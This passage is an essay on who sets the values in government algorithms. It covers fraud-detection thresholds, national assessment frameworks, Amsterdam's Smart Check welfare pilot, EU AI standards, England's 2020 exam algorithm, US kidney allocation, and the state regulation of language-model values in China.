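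One approach is to rank the values. A court that ranks accuracy above transparency must choose a secret tool over an open one even if the secret tool avoids only one mistake in 1,000, while a court with the opposite ranking must choose the open tool even if it makes 200 more mistakes. Few people would accept either result. Petersen found no scholar or organisation that had worked out a detailed ranking for AI. The closest was a 2020 European Commission document that seems to place human flourishing, progress and innovation above all other values, without ranking those three.

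Value monism, the view that only one thing is valuable in itself, avoids ranking values. If that thing is well-being, the court should choose whichever tool produces more of it. But the court would have to guess how many mistakes offenders could expose if they saw the factors, and compare an unnecessary year in prison with a burglary that a longer sentence would prevent. Philosophers also disagree about what well-being is. People who disagreed about accuracy and transparency would probably disagree about these questions instead.

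Petersen prefers to accept that some conflicts have no uniquely right answer. This has problems too, because nobody has a reliable test for telling an irresolvable conflict from one that people have not thought about hard enough, and the court still needs a tool. He suggests that a society has thought hard enough once everyone affected has been heard and scholars, the public and parliament have properly debated the values. Decision-makers could then explain which value their choice respects, which it violates, and why they accept that. He does not rule out tossing a coin if both options are right and delay would be worse.

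Official procedures differ in whether they require a team that configures fraud software to write down which value it gave up when setting a threshold. The team can do this even though it can't ask for a parliamentary debate about every threshold.

### The British list

In its 2025 framework, the UK Government warns that principles may conflict, for example when teams collect demographic data to detect bias. It suggests that teams engage with affected communities, consult legal and human rights frameworks, balance proportionality and necessity, ensure inclusive deliberation, and monitor the results.

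These suggestions would help the benefits agency gather what it needs to choose between its two thresholds, but they might not settle the choice. Claimants' groups would probably favour the high threshold, and taxpayers' groups the low one. The law might permit both. Proportionality requires that the harm to honest claimants not be excessive for the amount of fraud caught, which is the point in dispute. Monitoring would show how many mistakes of each kind the software made, but not how many are acceptable. Deliberation could produce a decision, but the government does not specify who should decide if the participants disagree.

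The framework is stronger on responsibility. Each project needs a senior responsible owner, who carries the main risk, and records of who made each decision and on what evidence. An auditor could therefore trace a threshold to a named official, if the team recognised setting it as a decision worth recording. Teams working on AI should also complete a self-assessment tool, which the UK Government offers to capture information and share lessons with colleagues. The government also accepts that when the risks are high, the right choice "might be to not use the system at all", but it leaves the team to judge whether the risks are high.

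Scores can make such judgements look more settled than they are. Under the previous version, the *Data Ethics Framework* (2020), teams scored their own projects to find which aspects needed more work. A team can use a low transparency score to identify a weakness, but not to decide whether to accept that weakness in exchange for accuracy. The UK Statistics Authority's *2021 Self assessment guidance* (2022) describes a form for research projects that calculates an average ethical risk and suggests a course of action. An average can hide a serious problem. If a form scored ten items from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk), a project with one 3 and nine 1s would average 1.2. The Authority's form does include weightings for sensitive areas of research, and researchers send the completed form to a data ethics team that can review it.

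### The Dutch argument

Teams using the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (IAMA, from its Dutch initials) work through an argument in a fixed order. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry in 2021. In an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, a minister described it as a tool for mapping risks to human rights.

People with different jobs, such as a lawyer, a data scientist and the manager who wants the system, discuss a set of questions together. They begin with why the organisation wants an algorithm, which public values it should serve and which it might harm. They then discuss the data, the model and how staff will use the results. In the last part, they identify the fundamental rights affected, judge how seriously the system would interfere with them, and state the system's aim. They then ask whether the system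 would achieve that aim, whether something less intrusive would also achieve it, and whether the aim justifies the interference.

The question about less intrusive means could be very useful to the benefits agency, whose team might find that a text message reminding claimants to update their earnings would prevent half of all irregular claims. If the software then caught 200 of the remaining 250 and still flagged 1,000 honest people, the team would have to decide whether that was justified. IAMA sets no acceptable ratio of honest people flagged to irregular claims caught, but it does require the team to give reasons, which other people can dispute. A team that finds the interference unjustified should change or abandon its plan, but no outside body has to approve its conclusion.

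### The Canadian score

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that determines a project's impact level by turning a department's answers into a single number. Departments answer questions such as how vulnerable the affected people are and whether the system will replace human decisions that require judgement or discretion. German law forbids fully automating discretion, whereas on the Canadian form replacing such decisions adds points, which low scores on other questions can offset.

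A project with up to 25 per cent of the possible points is at level 1, one with up to 50 per cent is at level 2, and one with up to 75 per cent is at level 3. Required safeguards do not lower the level, but departments can also earn points for precautions through their answers to questions on matters such as consultation and data quality. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the precaution points, the project's impact score is reduced by 15 per cent. With that reduction, a project at 56 per cent would fall below 50 and move from level 3 to level 2, where a person no longer has to make the final decision.

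The form resembles value monism because it converts every consideration into points. The officials who designed it decided how much a claimant's vulnerability should count relative to careful data checks, and each department that completes it adopts their weights. In one question, departments must describe any trade-offs they considered between clients' interests and the programme's objectives. The benefits agency could answer with its nine-to-one ratio or with a sentence about balancing efficiency and fairness, and neither answer would affect the score.

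### Ranking principles in a workshop

Britain's Ministry of Justice, which runs courts and prisons, asks its teams to rank conflicting values themselves. Its *Principles to Practice* (2025) introduces a framework developed with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for data science and AI. The framework's five principles are sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data responsibility (SAFE-D).

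The Ministry of Justice's *Design Phase Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025) advises teams to set aside 60 to 90 minutes for a workshop. Participants spend five to ten minutes writing possible risks on sticky notes, then group them into themes. They number the principles from 1 (high priority) to 5 (low) and agree on what each one means for their project. Afterwards they complete a "Litmus Test" of three or four questions on each principle, such as whether the system will work the same for all groups and, if not, why.

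Ranking the principles separately for each project avoids the worst problem with a universal order, but a ranking still doesn't show how much of one value a team would give up for another. Two teams could both put fairness first and choose different thresholds. The instructions also favour the project, because participants are meant to prioritise the principles that matter most to its success and fit its aims. If the aim is to catch more fraud, a principle that hinders this could be ranked near the bottom, even though it may be the one the team most needs to consider.

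The Ministry of Justice's *Introduction to the MOJ AI and Data Science Ethics Framework (text only)* (2025) makes the project team responsible for completing the process, and the ministry's data ethics team can help. Teams may set "red lines", such as types of data they will not use, but the Litmus Test has no pass mark.

| Procedure | What officials write down | Who checks it | Can an answer stop a project? |
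|---|---|---|---|
| UK framework and self-assessment | Decisions, evidence and the people responsible | The senior responsible owner; independent reviewers where appropriate | Only if the team or owner decides the risks are too high |
| Netherlands: IAMA | Public values, effects on rights, and reasons why any interference is justified | The participants and their organisation | Yes, if they conclude that the interference is unjustified |
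| Canada: Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Scored answers and a description of trade-offs | Outside experts from level 2 upwards | No score forbids a system, but level 4 has required ministers' approval |
| UK: SAFE-D | A ranking, project-specific definitions and Litmus Test answers | The project team, with optional help | Only if the team sets a red line or decides to stop |

### Do teams use these procedures?

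Computer Weekly's *Government updates data ethics framework* reports that before the 2020 revision, the Government Digital Service found "little awareness" of Britain's ethics framework across government. Five years later, the service found that the volume and variety of guidance, without clear signposts, made things difficult for people, according to UKAuthority's *GDS to update Data Ethics Framework* (2025).

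In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University found about 300 uses of automation and AI in Canada's federal government, but the government had published only 18 assessments. The gap is larger than the actual lack of compliance, because the directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions about people outside government.

The Ministry of Justice has tried SAFE-D on its Violence in Prisons Estimator, which estimates how many violent incidents each prisoner may be involved in over the next year. The data scientist in charge said the process helped his team reassure its partners and plan how to monitor the tool. Staff who rely on the estimates have to weigh the safety of other prisoners against restrictions on a prisoner who would not have harmed anyone. The ministry's announcement does not mention how the team approached that choice. The ministry's *How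 to assess whether your service is ethical* (2025) describes another exercise, in which teams give issues a risk score and write down what to do about them. The ministry says several teams found it valuable. These opinions come from the organisation that produced the exercises, and they don't establish whether any project turned out differently.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Journalists later obtained the model, its documentation and results from real applicants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces the journalists' main article, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains their analysis.

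Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the initial screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it did investigate. Officials projected it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

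The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. It scored applications on 15 characteristics, including assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists an IAMA among several completed assessments. It also includes a commitment that an employee would check each flag before a colleague investigated, and that someone else would make the final decision.

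The city had to define fairness before it could test for bias. Lighthouse Reports compares the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under four definitions.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
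| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

A larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, but non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every other measure. Officials made a value judgement and gave a reason for it, which most agencies do not do. They chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because needless investigations do harm and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. They decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong because they thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency.

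Their standard did not account for the share of each group that had nothing to investigate. In these data, that share was 53 per cent for Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for the others (the third row divided by the fourth). If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15 per cent of each group, a blameless Dutch applicant would have had a 28 per cent chance of being flagged (15/53), and a blameless non-Dutch applicant about 37 per cent (15/40).

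### The council that said no

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In autumn 2021 city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates, and they returned for two more meetings. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected to treating age as a sign of risk, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing what it called a disproportionate amount of personal data when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

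The developers removed age and reduced the number of variables, but continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may be right, but the council's objection on proportionality did not depend on a fault that developers could fix. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* similarly reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised other benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

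The city also claimed in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check was proportionate, because a more accurate model would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. Officials were comparing Smart Check with their caseworkers, while the council was weighing the intrusion against the amount of fraud. Both comparisons are reasonable, and a completed assessment could include both without deciding which should prevail.

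### Correcting one bias and finding another

In May 2022 the developers tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for applicants. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

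The developers used a method called reweighting to correct the model's bias by nationality. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western ones. They did the reverse among the rest. The model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. But the groups differed more than before in the share of flags that were wrong, as tends to happen when one group has a higher rate of applications that deserve investigation. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

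Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The city went ahead with a pilot in the spring and summer of 2023 and used the model to score nearly 1,600 real applications. Both biases had reversed, and the model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

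The two evaluations disagree about how well the model worked. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one would uncover a problem barely changed. According to a project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The difficulty may lie partly in how the model was compared with the old method. The journalists' main article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the old selection process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

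The threshold also involved a value judgement, which the tests for bias between groups did not cover. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. By the error-cost formula, this treats a needless investigation as about 1.3 times as bad as a missed problem (0.56/0.44), as long as a score of 0.56 means a probability of 56 per cent. It probably did not mean that in the pilot. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Suppose the true shares were 50 and 7 per cent and nothing else differed. The odds at the threshold would then be

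(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096,

or a probability of about 9 per cent. Investigating at that level treats one missed problem as being as bad as about ten needless investigations. The calculation is rough, but it fits the conclusion of Lighthouse Reports that the threshold was too low. Without anyone deciding to, the city may have moved from treating needless investigations as the worse mistake to accepting ten of them to avoid one miss.

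### Was stopping a success?

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure it could prevent discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. De Koning and others had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated it had spent around €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

There is a good case that the process worked, because the city tested its system on a limited number of people, measured the harm, and stopped before it became permanent. Many governments have discovered similar faults only after journalists or courts exposed them. The openresearch.amsterdam summary also describes the Participation Council's role as crucial, since the council's advice changed the model and the politicians who ended the project shared its concerns.

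However, the council had advised the city to stop 20 months before the alderman did, and none of the completed assessments had prevented the pilot. The pilot ended because measurements showed a bias that the responsible politician did not want to defend. If it had shown equal error shares and fewer investigations, the city would probably have continued, and the objection that the whole exercise was disproportionate would have remained unanswered. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said councillors were told about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. She thought the many protocols had obscured political questions that "you cannot put into a checkbox", such as what kind of profiling is justified.

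De Zwart questioned the system's purpose and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, thought the decision to end the project also needed defending, because it meant going back to caseworkers whose selections the city had found to be biased too. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

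## Who has the authority to choose the values?

In Amsterdam, developers, welfare recipients, an alderman and the elected city council all had views on Smart Check. Each could claim a say because the developers understood the model, the recipients would live with its mistakes, and voters had chosen the politicians. When such groups disagree, somebody needs the authority to decide, and national guidance often does not specify who.

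### Five candidates

| Candidate | Claim to decide | Role in guidance or law |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Voters elected them | Set legal limits on full automation (Germany, Finland) |
| Ministers and agencies | They answer to parliament and know the service | Approve significant automated decisions (UK, 2023); provide a senior owner for each project (UK, 2025) |
| Developers and suppliers | They understand the system | Record and explain their assumptions (UK, 2025) |
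| Standards bodies | They bring technical experts together | Fill in the details of the EU's AI Act |
| Affected people | They bear the consequences | Take part in engagement by agencies (New Zealand, UK) |

Most of these roles do not include choosing values. An official who engages with benefit claimants has to listen to them but may do the opposite of what they want. A senior owner may be accountable for a project without knowing that it has a threshold.

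Suppose parliament has allowed the benefits agency to use software, the minister has approved the project and a senior owner has signed the paperwork. The supplier has set the low threshold as the default, but a data scientist switches to the high one because investigators can't handle so many flags. She thinks she has solved a staffing problem, but she has also decided how the agency weighs its two kinds of error.

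When a document names no one to choose the values, the choice tends to fall to whoever configures the software, as may have happened with Amsterdam's threshold. Researchers make similar choices earlier, when they decide which understanding of fairness to build into their measures, and Wong (2020) observes in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that the public rarely informs those decisions. An agency can keep the decision for itself if it recognizes that there is one to make, as Durham's police force did when it treated some of HART's errors as worse than others.

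### Can accurate software lack legitimacy?

A public decision has democratic legitimacy if people have good reason to accept it as binding even when they think it is wrong. One argument, built on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory of democracy, is that machine learning can undermine legitimacy however accurate it is. On this view, a legitimate administrative decision must meet three conditions:

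- It serves the ends that the democratic lawmaker chose.
- It rests on reasons that connect those ends, through the law, to the facts of the individual case.
- The people subject to it can find out those reasons.

Accurate software can meet the condition about ends. If parliament wants the agency to recover overpayments, a model that finds them serves that purpose. The condition about reasons is harder to meet. Police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car that speeding drivers often own. A score of 14 per cent is more like the sports car, since it only shows that a claimant resembles people whose claims turned out to be irregular. The software also fails the condition about access if nobody can interpret the model or the supplier keeps it secret.

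The demand for individual reasons is probably too strict for deciding whom to check. Many people consider it fair for customs officers to search some travellers at random, even though no fact about a traveller explains why they picked her. The demand is much more persuasive when an agency stops someone's money.

Supporters of the argument accept that an agency may use machine learning if officials have given public reasons for introducing it and if people who can explain their decisions still handle appeals. The benefits agency would have to give public reasons for its threshold, because saying only that the software finds fraud would not tell an honest claimant why the agency accepts a one-in-ten chance of investigating her. But this test applies to how the agency justifies its choice, and the agency would still need someone entitled to make that choice.

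### Fairness as a political question

By 2018 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan could list 21 definitions of fairness. Wong thinks choosing a fairness measure is a political act, because different measures serve different people. A judge using COMPAS wants to know how many of the people it labels dangerous will reoffend. A defendant cares more about his chance of being wrongly labeled dangerous, and a member of a minority wants that chance to be no higher than anyone else's. Since no imperfect tool can satisfy all of them when reoffending rates differ between groups, whoever chooses the measure also chooses whose interests come first.

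Wong thinks that following anti-discrimination law is not enough to avoid the problem. Wong accepts that such laws help to identify common kinds of discrimination, but software can also disadvantage groups that no statute protects, such as people who share an unusual pattern of earnings, and legislatures are slow to act. Wong appeals instead to the principle that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, directly or through representatives.

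To put this into practice, Wong adapts a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin designed for deciding which treatments a health service should fund. It has four requirements. Decision-makers must publish their choice and their reasons. They must rely only on reasons that would seem relevant to fair-minded people who want terms everyone can accept. People must be able to challenge the choice, and decision-makers must revise it when new evidence or arguments appear. A public regulator must make sure that the other three requirements are met. Wong adds that the published account should explain in plain language who stands to gain or lose.

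Critics have pointed out that Daniels and Sabin never properly defined "fair-minded". Wong discusses a replacement by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers should look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, they should choose the option most acceptable to the people who like it least, and not let overall efficiency override the claims of vulnerable people.

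Under this rule, the benefits agency should fairly clearly choose the high threshold. Suppose each irregular claim costs £2,000. The high threshold misses 150 more of them than the low one, which costs £300,000, or one penny for each of 30 million taxpayers. No taxpayer has a complaint as serious as that of an honest claimant who can't pay her rent. But the same reasoning would favour checking nobody, because paying all 500 irregular claims would cost £1 million, or about 3 pence per taxpayer. More people would presumably cheat if the checks stopped, which gives the agency some reason to keep them. Anyone who thinks that many small losses can add up to a serious one will still reject the rule, and that view is also reasonable.

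### How much public input does a technical body need?

Not every piece of software needs a public debate. Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, offers a way to decide how much democratic input unelected bodies such as central banks and food safety agencies need. These bodies often defend their independence by saying that politicians set the goals and experts only find the means. Fjørtoft replies that experts must also decide which errors to risk, as anyone who sets a threshold does. The need for democratic input therefore rises with the likelihood of error and the seriousness of its consequences.

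If both are low, public consultation may not be worth the effort, and a body may only need to be open about its value judgements. Fjørtoft puts central banks in the middle of the scale. Frontex, the EU's border agency, is near the top because migration is very hard to predict and mistakes can directly affect migrants. By this standard, software that sorts a department's post needs little public input. The benefits software needs much more, since most of the people it flags at the low threshold are honest and an investigation can do them real harm.

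Fjørtoft thinks the public could help decide how much worse a missed fraud is than a false flag, but does not want voters to settle questions of fact, such as whether a particular claim is irregular. The values should also be the public's rather than the private values of whichever expert is doing the work, and officials might learn the public's values through surveys or deliberative forums.

As with Singapore's grid, someone still has to judge how serious an error is before placing an institution on the scale. Fjørtoft answers that the scale is meant for evaluating institutions, not for decision-makers to apply directly. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it limits its use in guidance, because an agency rating its own software could conclude that false flags do little harm.

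### The case against wide participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. Wide participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing forms of government, and uses so many resources that it causes injustices. It can also overlook moral problems and create new ones, and it is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. Himmelreich would rather make public administration more democratic.

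Simple arithmetic illustrates the objection about resources. A citizens' jury of 24 people that meets for four days takes 96 days of jurors' time. A jury for each of the Dutch central government's 433 AI systems would take about 41,600 days, not counting the time of the staff and experts who would brief them.

The people who attend a public consultation may not represent everyone else. A cleaner with two jobs is less likely to attend than a retired lawyer. If the agency invites only claimants, it will hear as little about missed fraud as it does from appeals. Those who attend may also depend on the officials they are supposed to question to explain the system to them. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that two common ways of explaining algorithms, disclosing how they work and telling people what would have changed their result, leave the public dependent on AI experts and government officials.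 Pamuk proposes explanations that help the public scrutinise those in power.

Elected politicians also have a mandate that a consultation lacks. If voters chose a government that promised to be strict about fraud, it is not obvious why 200 people who answered a questionnaire should be able to soften that policy. As with appeals, this objection is weaker when the threshold is only a supplier's default setting.

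In *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann et al. accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but argue that eight common objections to it are mistaken. Much of the disagreement depends on what participation means. An agency can avoid most of the burden of participation if it consults people about a type of system, such as all benefit checks, and asks a minister to set the maximum share of honest claimants that any such check may flag. Himmelreich might well regard that as better administration.

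### Technical standards in Europe

The European Union has given part of the choice to technical standards bodies. At the European Commission's request, two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing "harmonised standards" for high-risk AI systems. Once the Commission endorses a standard and publishes a reference to it, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. Companies may comply in other ways, but few will want to give up that presumption.

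The requirements themselves are full of value judgements, as Veale showed in *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, which examined the Commission's original proposal. Under Article 9, providers must reduce a system's risks until the remaining, or residual, risk is "judged acceptable". Veale asks whether such risks concern individuals, groups or communities, and who identifies the groups. If the benefits software rarely harms any one claimant but often harms seasonal workers as a group, the answers could determine whether its risks are judged acceptable.

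Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". Veale points out that someone must choose how to measure accuracy, since some measures penalise a system that works badly for particular groups and others don't. Veale also asks whether any level of performance is too low to permit. Lawmakers kept that phrase in the final Act.

The standards are very late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Partly because of the delay,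 lawmakers postponed the rules for uses such as public benefits until December 2027 and the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from May, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Parliament and the member states left the question of what risk is acceptable to the standards bodies, whose experts propose to leave it to the provider. A benefits agency that commissions software and puts it into service under its own name is a provider and would have to set the criteria itself. If it bought a finished product, the supplier would set them.

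The experts had good reasons for restraint, since a single standard has to cover recruitment, exams, benefits and much else, and no one elected its drafters to decide how many honest claimants an agency may investigate. But Veale had anticipated the result. Discussing how unsure a system must be before it warns its user, he wrote that standards bodies that leave such matters to providers are "not really placing a standard on the market at all". The draft may still change. DIN, Germany's national standards body, lists a German public comment period from 11 September to 11 November 2026 in its catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* (2026).

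It is also unclear whose views the drafters represent. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the work as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The campaign group counted 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members as working for companies or consultancies, and 9 per cent for civil society. After the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, the European Commission replied that it had no official statistics, but cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ because an independent expert can also be a consultant with corporate clients. Outsiders can't check, because the code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

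The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It sends observers to meetings, reviews the finished texts, and subsidises groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. But it calls standardisation "a private, independently operating activity" and says it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as a standard fits the law. This division of labour is reasonable for deciding the shape of a plug, but much harder to defend when the technical content includes how much risk to people's fundamental rights is acceptable.

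In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to discuss the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she called these issues significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

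### England's exam grades in 2020

An algorithm can fail even when a minister has set its aim and the public has had a chance to comment, as happened in England in 2020. When the pandemic closed schools, the government cancelled the summer exams, including A-levels, which decide most university places. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to maintain grade standards as far as possible and keep the spread of grades similar to that of previous years. Ofqual then held a two-week public consultation in April, which asked, among other things, whether a school's past results should count for more than its teachers' grades. It received more than 12,000 responses.

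Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's model largely ignored the teachers' grades. It predicted the spread of grades from the school's recent results, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned grades in rank order. If 5 per cent of a school's past pupils had failed a subject, and 20 pupils with similar earlier exam results were due to take it in 2020, the model would fail one of them (0.05 × 20 = 1), even if the teachers thought all 20 would pass.

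Ofqual had a defensible reason for not simply using teachers' grades, which would have raised the share of A-level entries with an A or A* from about 25 to 38 per cent. That seemed unfair to pupils from other years. But the model put fairness between years ahead of fairness to individual pupils, and it especially disadvantaged strong pupils at schools with weak past results. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because they had too little past data, and this exception tended to help private schools.

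On 13 August pupils learned that the model had lowered about 39 per cent of the A-level grades their teachers had submitted. They protested in the streets, and on 17 August Ofqual withdrew the results. Pupils received their teachers' grades, or the calculated ones if those were higher.

### Kidneys in the United States

The United States took about ten years to agree on a new algorithm for allocating kidneys from dead donors, as David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Congress created a national transplant network in 1984, and federal rules required it to make good use of organs and share them fairly, but didn't specify how to balance the two. Under the old system, a patient's place on the waiting list depended mainly on how long they had waited.

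At a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, the network's experts proposed giving much more weight to the years of life each transplant would add. If a kidney would give a 25-year-old 20 more years and a 60-year-old 5 more, the younger patient would usually come first. The plan would have saved more years of life overall, but older patients and others objected that it gave them too little chance of a transplant. The network dropped it. The network also abandoned a later proposal to match donors and patients by age, after federal officials warned that it might break age discrimination law.

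The rule that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. The 20 per cent of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20 per cent of adult patients whom doctors expect to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time remains the main consideration for most other patients. The network now counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helps patients whose doctors were slow to put them on the list, many of them Black. Before adopting the rule, the network published simulations of how it would affect patients of different ages and races.

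The long debate was flawed. Transplant professionals did most of the arguing, and few patients had the time or health to follow it for years. It also left in place a medical formula that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were, which delayed when many of them could start accumulating waiting time. The network did not ban the formula until 2022.

### Comparing the two cases

| | English exam grades | US kidneys |
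|---|---|---|
| Who set the aim | The education secretary, before the consultation | Congress and federal officials in general terms, the transplant network in detail |
| Time for public argument | Two weeks of formal consultation | About ten years |
| When the public could see the effects on groups | On results day | Before the network adopted the rule |
| Response to objections | Ofqual kept the main aim | The network dropped its first plan |
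| Outcome | Withdrawn after four days | In force since 2014, with later changes |

The English consultation came after the minister had settled the most important value judgement. People could comment on how to keep grades in line with previous years, but they had little chance to change that aim. The kidney debate was about what the aim should be, and patients could see from the simulations what people like them would lose under each proposal.

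The two cases differ in too many other ways to conclude that the kidney rule survived because of public participation. Ofqual had only a few months, during a pandemic. Pupils all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions, while a kidney patient rarely learns who received the organ he might have had. The government could also satisfy angry pupils by awarding higher grades, but officials could not create more kidneys.

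The English case shows that a minister's direction and a public consultation are not always enough to make people accept an algorithm's results. The American case shows that experts, officials and patients can argue openly about an algorithm's values and eventually agree on a version that lasts. Neither case shows how often such outcomes occur, and both are well known largely because of how they ended. Acceptance is also an imperfect sign of legitimacy, since the formula that disadvantaged Black kidney patients went largely unchallenged for years.

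## What happens when a government prescribes the values?

A government can also settle who chooses a system's values by prescribing them itself. China and the United States have both done this for large language models, the software behind chatbots. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", while American agencies may buy only models that are truthful and free of ideology.

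### One model in many agencies

HART served one police force and one kind of decision, but a language model is usually finished before any agency buys it. Its developer selects the training text, adjusts the model by rewarding some sample answers over others, and often adds a system prompt (standing instructions that users may never see). At each step the developer judges what makes a good answer, and the agencies that use the model have no part in those judgements.

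A cleaner claiming benefits might report lower wages than her employer does, and an investigator at the benefits agency might ask a model to summarise her file. "The claimant under-reported her wages" and "the two figures differ" would both be acceptable summaries, but the first makes an investigation more likely. The tax authority and the housing office may use the same model, so its usual phrasing could affect her there too.

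Sharing a model also changes how harm is distributed. If three agencies use unrelated models, and each has a 10 per cent chance of describing a man's file unfairly, the chance that at least one does is 27.1 per cent (1 − 0.9³), and the chance that all three do is 0.1 per cent (0.1³). If they share a model that treats his file the same way each time, both chances are 10 per cent. Fewer people are then described unfairly, but those who are will be described unfairly by all three agencies.

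Most guidance on generative AI leaves this problem to the official using the tool. Under Canada's guide, federal staff should check generated text for bias and for consistency with the government's values, and write prompts that draw out a range of perspectives. Australian public servants must be able to explain and take responsibility for any advice they produce with these tools. These practices are sensible, but an official who reads one summary can't tell whether the model's summaries are harsh on claimants in general.

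The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (Cyberspace Administration of China and National Development and Reform Commission, 2025) urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as higher ones, without specifying how to choose a model. Sharing systems may prevent careless purchases, but it spreads one model's values further.

### China's core socialist values

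China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. An organisation that uses a model without offering it to the public is exempt, so the rules would cover a chatbot that answers claimants' questions but not a tool that summarises their files for investigators.

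The measures require providers to uphold the core socialist values, a set of 12 that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012, including freedom, equality, justice, patriotism and harmony. People could disagree about how to rank these values, just as they could about Australia's eight principles. But the measures also list prohibited content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, and false information. Developers therefore need to keep certain statements out of their systems' answers more than they need to work out what harmony requires.

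Chinese officials also recognise that values enter a model during development, and they regulate that stage directly. Providers must take steps to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data and optimise models, as well as when they run the service. They must also write clear rules for the people who label training data.

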